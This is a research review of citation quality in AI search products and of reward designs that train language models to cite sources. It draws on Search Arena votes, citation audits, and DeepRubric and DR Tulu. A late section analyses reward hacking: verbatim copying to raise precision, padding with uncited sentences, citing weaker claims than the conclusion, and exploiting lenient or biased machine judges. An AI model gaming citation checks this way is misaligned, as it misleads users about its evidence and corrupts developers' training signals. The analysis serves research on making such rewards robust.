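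The sample was also small. If each of the 780 conversations supplied one vote and the variables had a standard deviation of 1, each coefficient would have a margin of error of about ±0.14. Voters could therefore have valued the two kinds of citation quite differently without the regression detecting it. Contradicting citations are probably rare, so the lack of a significant result for them is weak evidence that voters don't mind them.

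The "irrelevant" label also covered more than off-topic sources, because the labelling prompt had no option for a page on the right subject that lacked the key fact. Among the citations labelled irrelevant, the researchers found loosely related sources, invented connections and claims that differed subtly from the page. Many of these must have resembled the sentence about mains electricity reaching Harnsworth, which could fool even a voter who opened the source.

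Voters' preferences among types of source were much weaker. After allowing for the number of citations, one more unit of technology sites (0.073), blogs and forums (0.061) or social media (0.057) raised the odds of winning by 6% to 8%, while one more unit of Wikipedia (−0.071) lowered them by about 7%. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events. In one example, the losing answer cited Wikipedia for sports news and the winner cited the sports section of a news outlet. Voters may therefore have had good reasons, unrelated to reliability, for rejecting these answers. But a model trained on these votes would learn to avoid Wikipedia, which GopherCite's raters had to treat as always correct.

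### Other explanations for the votes

In a post for Search Arena's visitors, King, Miroyan and Wu wrote that "simply having more citations makes a model more likely to win", even if users don't click the links. But the Search Arena paper describes the analysis as purely correlational, and the released data record votes, not whether anyone opened a source.

Length is the most obvious alternative explanation for the link between citations and votes. A longer answer has more claims to cite, and the published description of the regression on citation labels mentions no control for length. Voters may also have preferred answers with more facts, which also had more citations. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found, in about 7,000 Search Arena comparisons, that votes correlated with how many key facts an answer contained.

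The topic is less of a problem, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. But the link between citation count and winning was strongest for requests for analysis, and the researchers could not detect it for requests for practical guidance.

The overall score for each model removes much of the effect of model quality, since a model that wins often for other reasons gets a high score. But citation habits differ greatly between companies. In about 14,000 logs from the same platform, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* found that Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of answers, while Perplexity's Sonar cited three or four pages per question. These differences make it harder to separate the effect of the citations from that of everything else about the model.

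The labels add further uncertainty. Miroyan and colleagues say that experts validated a subset, but give no accuracy figure, and machine labels often differ from people's, as they did at TREC. Random labelling mistakes would make supporting and irrelevant citations look more alike than they are, but such mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If truly irrelevant citations earned no votes, the two groups would look equally valuable only if good citations were nearly as common among those labelled "irrelevant" as among those labelled "supporting", which would make the labels almost worthless.

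Miroyan and colleagues randomised how citations looked, showing either the company's own format or a standard one, and this had no significant effect on votes. They also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, where voters could not see any citations. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties, but voters significantly preferred the search version for factual questions. Voters can thus favour the better-informed answer even when they see no citations. The missing experiment would show people the same answer with supporting citations, irrelevant ones or none.

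### An audit of four products in 2023

People who are asked to check citations find many faults that votes do not record. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search products in early 2023. The 34 raters, recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, had to pass a qualifying test and spent about four minutes on each answer.

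Citation recall was the share of sentences fully supported by their combined citations. Raters judged support using the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. Almost every sentence needed support, even "The sky is blue", whereas WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without it.

Citation precision was the share of citations that supported the sentence they were attached to. A citation that supported only part of a sentence counted if no single citation supported the whole sentence but together they did. For example, if a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and cites one page for each, both citations count.

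| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Most answers had one rater, but a sample of 250 had three. Pairs of raters agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence, and 82.2% on whether a sentence had full support from its citations. If we treat the first judgement as yes-or-no, with about three quarters of citations passing, chance agreement would be about 62% and kappa about 0.53.

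Liu and colleagues also report that the answers raters found most useful tended to have the worst citations. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision and −0.53 with citation recall. Raters scored usefulness before they saw the citations, so the citations can't have influenced those scores.

Both correlations can be reproduced from the four product averages in the table, so each is based on four data points rather than thousands of answers. With four points, a correlation as strong as −0.96 would appear by chance about one time in twenty, and one as strong as −0.53 nearly half the time. The usefulness scores also span less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The audit doesn't show that better-cited answers from the same product seemed less useful.

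The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat copied its sources most closely, so its sentences were well supported but sometimes irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it cited two pages about biological evolution. In GopherCite's terms, its answer was supported but not very plausible. YouChat discussed society but cited nothing, which made its answer plausible but unsupported.

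### How accurate citations are now

Links now almost always work, but the linked page often does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the facts. The table shows four of the 11 leading commercial models.

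| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These were the best and worst support scores among the commercial models, and two in between. A large share of the faulty citations therefore led to a page on the right topic, and a quick look is least likely to catch that kind of error.

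When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and pages that were on topic stayed above 92% for both models. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

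Some features of the audit may have lowered the scores. A language model judged whether the cited sources supported the text, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements but did not publish its accuracy. Software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have applied to only some of them. Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own research program, so the scores may differ from those of the companies' products.

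An audit of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, found far fewer faults. About one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources, according to *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026). Other results vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality.

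The tests differ too much to show whether citations have improved since 2023. A short summary of a common topic is easier to support than a long report that combines dozens of pages. Even when every link in a long report works, a substantial share of its citations probably still don't fully support their claims.

Citations can also be missing. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Some claims in the answers came from pages that the model had found but not cited, so a user who checked only the listed sources would wrongly conclude that the model had no evidence for them.

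### How often people open the sources

For *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 people with technical expertise, mostly PhD students, researchers and industry specialists. Three took part in a pilot. The other 21 each joined a 90-minute video call and thought aloud as they put questions to an AI search product and to Google, first from their own field and then on debated issues. Seven people used each AI product.

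| Average per question | Perplexity | Bing Copilot | YouChat | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources hovered over | 2.12 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 11.81 |
| Sources opened | 1.29 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 3.80 |

The AI products cited three sources per answer on average, so people opened about a third of them. The gap between these products and Google exaggerates the difference in how much people check sources, since Google users usually have to open a page to get an answer. The researchers were watching and encouraged people to follow links, so people probably open fewer sources at home. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where nobody was watching, participants mostly didn't open the links.

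People checked sources less when they agreed with the premise of the question. The researchers asked participants for their opinions on debated issues, then gave them questions that leaned one way, such as why zoos should exist. Participants opened an average of 0.48 sources when the question matched their own view and 1.72 when it opposed their view. The products often followed the slant of the question, so participants checked least when the answer was likely to match what they already believed.

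Expertise helped people see faults that a vote might miss. All 21 participants complained of citations that did not support the text and of answers without enough detail. One knew enough about the subject to accept a claim as true, but still noticed that the source did not support it, saying "I don't know where it's even getting this information from". Another found the answers too childish for a scientific question. But not all of them checked the sources. One participant admitted, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it."

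Venkit and colleagues did not report separately how many sources people opened for questions in their own field, and did not have them judge a technical subject they knew nothing about, so the comments show what experts can notice but not how much more they notice than other users.

### Training on users' votes

Even if citations don't cause voters to prefer an answer, training on votes could still reward them, because a reward model learns whatever predicts the votes. If voters prefer answers with more facts, and those answers also have more citations, the reward model may score answers higher partly for their citations. Adding citations is easier than finding facts, so further training could produce answers with more citations and no more facts.

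Suppose the reward model gives an answer 0.273 points for being one unit ahead on irrelevant citations, and half of a language model's drafts have that advantage. If the drafts are otherwise equal, the formula of Shapira and colleagues predicts that training will raise the share of padded answers from 50% to 57% with β = 1, and to 69% with β = 3. Differences in other qualities would weaken the effect. But GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations in the audit by Onweller and colleagues and had the lowest support rate of the commercial models, so rewarding quantity could well lower the support rate.

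A conference poster by Miroyan and colleagues lists training models as one purpose of the vote data and gives the open model Olmo 3 as an example. Votes have one clear advantage over paid ratings, because voters know what they wanted from the answer. Votes are therefore a reasonable guide to whether an answer was useful, but not to whether its citations were sound.

The votes also don't show that instructed raters are indifferent to bad citations. GopherCite's raters rejected nearly all the human answers that DeepMind had paired with random sentences. They saw the quote and had to say whether it was enough to support the answer, while Search Arena's visitors only had to pick an answer. WebGPT's raters were in between, since OpenAI required them to check every claim in only some comparisons. A developer could test how closely such raters resemble ordinary voters by randomly swapping the citations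 in some answers and seeing whether the raters' overall preferences change.

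## Finer labels and automatic citation checks as rewards

A rater's vote for an answer does not show which claim or citation led the rater to choose it. Developers can instead label the parts of an answer separately and attach a reward to each. OpenAI collected this kind of detail for WebGPT but did not train on it. People supplied the labels in early experiments, but more recent ones use a machine judge, which can check every citation that a model writes during training.

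### Marking errors span by span

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used ambiguous questions, such as "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?", a year in which two people held the office. A small language model received each question with relevant Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer without citations. Fifteen raters marked text that was irrelevant, repeated or incoherent, facts that were wrong or unverifiable, and relevant information in the passages that the answer left out. They had to check facts only against the passages, so the label for facts measures whether the passages support a claim rather than whether it is true.

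Marking up one answer took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65. For the same time and money, the same raters could compare four answers to a question in pairs, which gave six preferences.

| What raters judged | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text (part of a sentence) | 83% | 69.6% |
| Wrong or unverifiable facts (sentence) | 92% | 77.8% |
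| Missing information (whole answer) | 85% | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | Lower than for the three error types | 57.2% |

Raters found 75% of answers incomplete, so they would agree about missing information roughly 62.5% of the time by chance, and their 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.60. They also had a human-written answer, which must have helped them agree on what was missing. The accuracy of the reward model for facts is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no error" would have scored roughly 68%, the share of labelled sentences in its training data that had no factual error. Still, all three reward models predicted their labels much better than the preference model predicted preferences.

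During reinforcement learning, the language model received rewards for relevance and facts as it wrote, and one for completeness at the end. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer wrongly says that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. A single preference score gives the whole answer −0.35. The separate rewards are:

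| Part of the answer | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | – |
| Correct sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | – |
| Whole answer | – | – | +0.3 |

The penalty now applies to the sentence that caused it. But the rewards still add up to +0.9 for an answer that gets the question wrong. This is because a false reply to the question is penalised no more than a false background detail.

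Raters then compared the trained models on 200 new questions. The model with separate rewards made fewer factual errors than the preference-trained model, and its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Preference training had also reduced factual errors, but it had increased irrelevant and repeated text. On overall quality, raters preferred the model with separate rewards on 61 questions (30.5%) and the preference-trained model on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. The finer rewards improved what they measured, but the difference in overall quality ratings could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether people liked the answers any better.

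Removing one reward at a time showed how much the rewards depended on each other. Without the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the reward for facts, the model answered directly and made up more. When asked what it cost to raise the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it answered about $2 billion, which is the passage's figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

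### A citation reward from a machine judge

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for documents and write long reports with citations. The model wrote 71,680 reports during reinforcement learning. If each report contained 20 claims, and a rater needed 73 seconds per claim (the time Rashkin's raters took for a conversational answer), checking every claim would take about 29,000 hours and cost about $480,000 at the $16.50 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid. Zhu and colleagues put their entire training budget at about $1,700.

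They adapted their citation reward from Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, which describes an earlier model of the same size. The model puts each cited claim inside a tag that names one or more snippets, the short extracts its search tools returned. The reward is then calculated as follows:

1. Software pairs the text in each tag with the snippets it names, and treats text outside the tags as uncited claims.
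2. For a cited claim, the machine judge reads the snippets and gives a recall score of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim scores 0 if the judge decides that it needs a citation and 1 if it does not.
3. The judge gives a precision score of 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. Uncited claims always get 1.
4. Software combines the two scores for each claim into F1, which is low if either score is low, and averages F1 over all the claims.

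The formulas are

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × format score

F1 is 0 if both scores are 0. Precision is less strict here than in the audit of AI search products, where a citation normally had to support its sentence. Here the snippets only have to contain some of the claim's key points.

To compute the format score, software multiplies the share of citations that point to a snippet the model actually retrieved by the share of cited passages that are not trivially short. It then multiplies the result by 0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count. Spread measures how evenly the citations are distributed through the report, and count reaches its maximum of 1 at six different sources.

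Suppose a report makes ten claims:

| Type of claim | Number | Recall | Precision | F1 for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partially supported | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, not supported | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs none | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean F1 is (4 + 0.67 + 3) / 10 ≈ 0.77. If the six citations name six real snippets and have a spread of 0.5, the format score is 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.95. The citation reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84.

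If none of the six cited claims had any support, the reward would still be 0.56, because the format score would not change and the three sentences that need no citation would still score 1 each.

The citation reward also makes up only a fifth of the total. Half comes from a rubric, a list of about seven criteria that a good report on the question should meet. The rest comes from correct formatting and sufficient searching. Replacing the unsupported citation in the example with a fully supporting one would add 0.012 to the total reward. Meeting one more of seven equally weighted criteria would add 0.071, about six times as much.

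### What the judge accepts as support

Under the prompt, the judge should call a statement fully supported when "most information in the statement" comes from the snippet. Rashkin's raters had to reject a text if even one detail lacked support. Suppose a sentence gives the Harnsworth lighthouse's height, builder and location as they appear in the snippet, but gets the date of its electric light wrong. The judge could still call the sentence fully supported. Under the same prompt, the statement and the matching parts of the snippet should also be "almost identical", which is stricter but favours copying over paraphrase.

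"Partially supported" covers statements in which a small part "is not mentioned or contradicts the snippet". Such a statement normally gets an F1 of 0.67, whereas TREC gave half a point for partial support.

GPT-4o's labels at TREC give a rough idea of how a judge's errors would weaken this reward. If the judge made the same errors and treated every snippet that gave full or partial support as relevant, citations that people had labelled fully supportive would earn an average F1 of 0.89, and those labelled unsupportive would earn 0.46. Replacing an unsupportive source with a fully supportive one would then raise the reward by 0.43, compared with a full point under a perfect judge. The people at TREC made mistakes too, and DeepRubric used a different model and prompt, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

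### Do citation rewards improve citations?

Both models cited much better after training. The table shows their results and those of OpenAI's Deep Research on ScholarQA-CS2, a test with 100 questions about scientific literature.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model with search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
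| DeepRubric after imitation | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |

A Gemini model scored the test, while the judges during training were GPT-4.1-mini for DR Tulu and a Qwen model for DeepRubric. The gains therefore do not depend on one judge's preferences, although different judges can share a bias. The comparison with OpenAI's product is less informative because commercial systems, as Shao and colleagues note, typically link to whole pages, while the two small models learned to cite short snippets. The results do not show how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic train their models to cite.

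The citation reward may not have caused most of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues tested different ways of building the rubric, but never removed the citation reward. Shao and colleagues removed it only partway through training, when they split one run in two at step 650 and continued both to step 1,300. The run that kept the citation reward averaged 60.6 across four tests, and the run without it averaged 61.2. On ScholarQA-CS2, where citations account for half the score, the results were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it.

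Both runs had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test shows only that continuing it for another 650 brought no visible benefit. In their main run, Shao and colleagues switched the reward off after step 650 because it no longer helped and the many calls to the judge greatly slowed training. Citation performance later dropped, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. This suggests the reward was necessary to maintain citation performance, but there was no parallel run to confirm it.

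The judge does not have to be stronger than the model being trained. When Shao and colleagues used DR Tulu's own starting model to write the rubrics and judge the reports, DR Tulu scored 85.3 on ScholarQA-CS2 after 1,000 steps, compared with 85.8 when they used GPT models.

Zhu and colleagues also had three evaluators judge each of 30 pairs of reports by DeepRubric and DR Tulu, without knowing which model wrote which report. The majority preferred DeepRubric's citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 12 ties. DeepRubric also won 15 to 7 on whether the evidence backed the claims. Both differences could be due to chance. Both models had trained with a citation reward, so the comparison cannot show whether people would notice the reward's effect.

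### Ways to game the checks

Copying is the simplest way to score well, because a snippet always supports a sentence lifted from it. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying to raise citation precision as an example of reward hacking. To counter such behaviour, they update the rubric during training. A language model compares several reports on the same question and adds criteria that penalise the bad habits it finds, which can include copying. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the relevance reward also discouraged copying, but the reward model for facts encouraged it by often misjudging paraphrased sentences.

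A model could also raise its score under DeepRubric's formula by adding sentences that need no citation, because each of them scores 1. Adding ten linking sentences to the ten-claim report would raise its mean F1 from 0.77 to 0.88 without improving any citation. Zhu and colleagues do not report that their model did this.

The tags also let a model cite a source for a claim that is easier to support than its conclusion. In one published answer, DR Tulu concludes that a particular gene variant most likely causes migraine by making a channel in nerve cells overactive. But one of the tags contains only the claim that this type of migraine is associated with such variants of the gene. A judge could correctly find that claim supported even if the source doesn't mention this variant. The answer also states that DR Tulu found no direct test of the variant, but that statement doesn't affect the citation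 reward.

Shao and colleagues found that a version of DR Tulu that skipped the imitation stage earned the highest reward during training but did much worse on the final tests. They suggest that it may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4.1-mini scored highly, although differences between the training and test rubrics could also explain the gap.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this more directly by planting biases in machine judges, such as a preference for self-praise. In several runs, the biased reward kept rising while the score from an unbiased judge fell or stopped improving. Other planted biases had no such effect, perhaps because the model rarely showed the favoured behaviour, so training had little chance to reinforce it. Models often cite sources on the right topic, so a judge that is lenient about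 such sources would be easy to exploit.

Even checking that a source exists can be unreliable. When Naboulsi looked up models' references in scholarly and legal databases, the results matched a person's labels on only 46% of a sample, because the searches couldn't distinguish works missing from the databases from invented ones. A reward based on such searches could discourage a model from citing obscure but real work. DR Tulu and DeepRubric avoid this problem by requiring every citation to name a retrieved snippet, which software can check exactly.

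### Rewards based on a known source

Some researchers use examples in which the right source is already known, so they don't need a judge to decide whether a source supports a claim. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper cited in a given published passage. The reward depends only on whether the model picks that paper. The model therefore can't exploit a lenient judge, but another paper might support the passage just as well, and published authors sometimes cite the wrong one.

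*MCite-RL* (2026) applies the idea to images, where the model cites evidence by drawing a box around it. Part of the reward is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. A box that contains the correct region but is twice its size scores 0.5, so the model gains nothing by citing a whole page. Both methods need training examples with a known source, which a user's new question doesn't have.

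### Omissions, unreliable sources and false claims

The rubric can catch some omissions that a citation check would miss. To write a rubric, Zhu and colleagues have a language model break a topic into smaller questions and search for documents on each. They instruct it to include at least one question about risks or failures and one about alternatives. A report that cites only the favourable trial of a remedy could lose marks for leaving out the other trials, if the search found them. GopherCite's raters saw a single quote and had no such rubric.

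Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the rubric helps a judge notice false details. They changed three to five facts, such as a name or a date, in each of 750 of DeepRubric's reports. The judge scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time with the rubric (counting ties as half), compared with 86.8% with a rubric based on an ordinary search for the question.

But errors in the source documents can carry over into the rubric's facts. Many of these facts come from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which the model also searched during training. For those questions, DeepRubric's reward treats Wikipedia as correct, much as GopherCite's raters had to. The citation reward also doesn't score the reliability of sources. If the county history with the misprinted date were among the documents, a report that repeated 1931 and cited that history would receive full marks for the claim.
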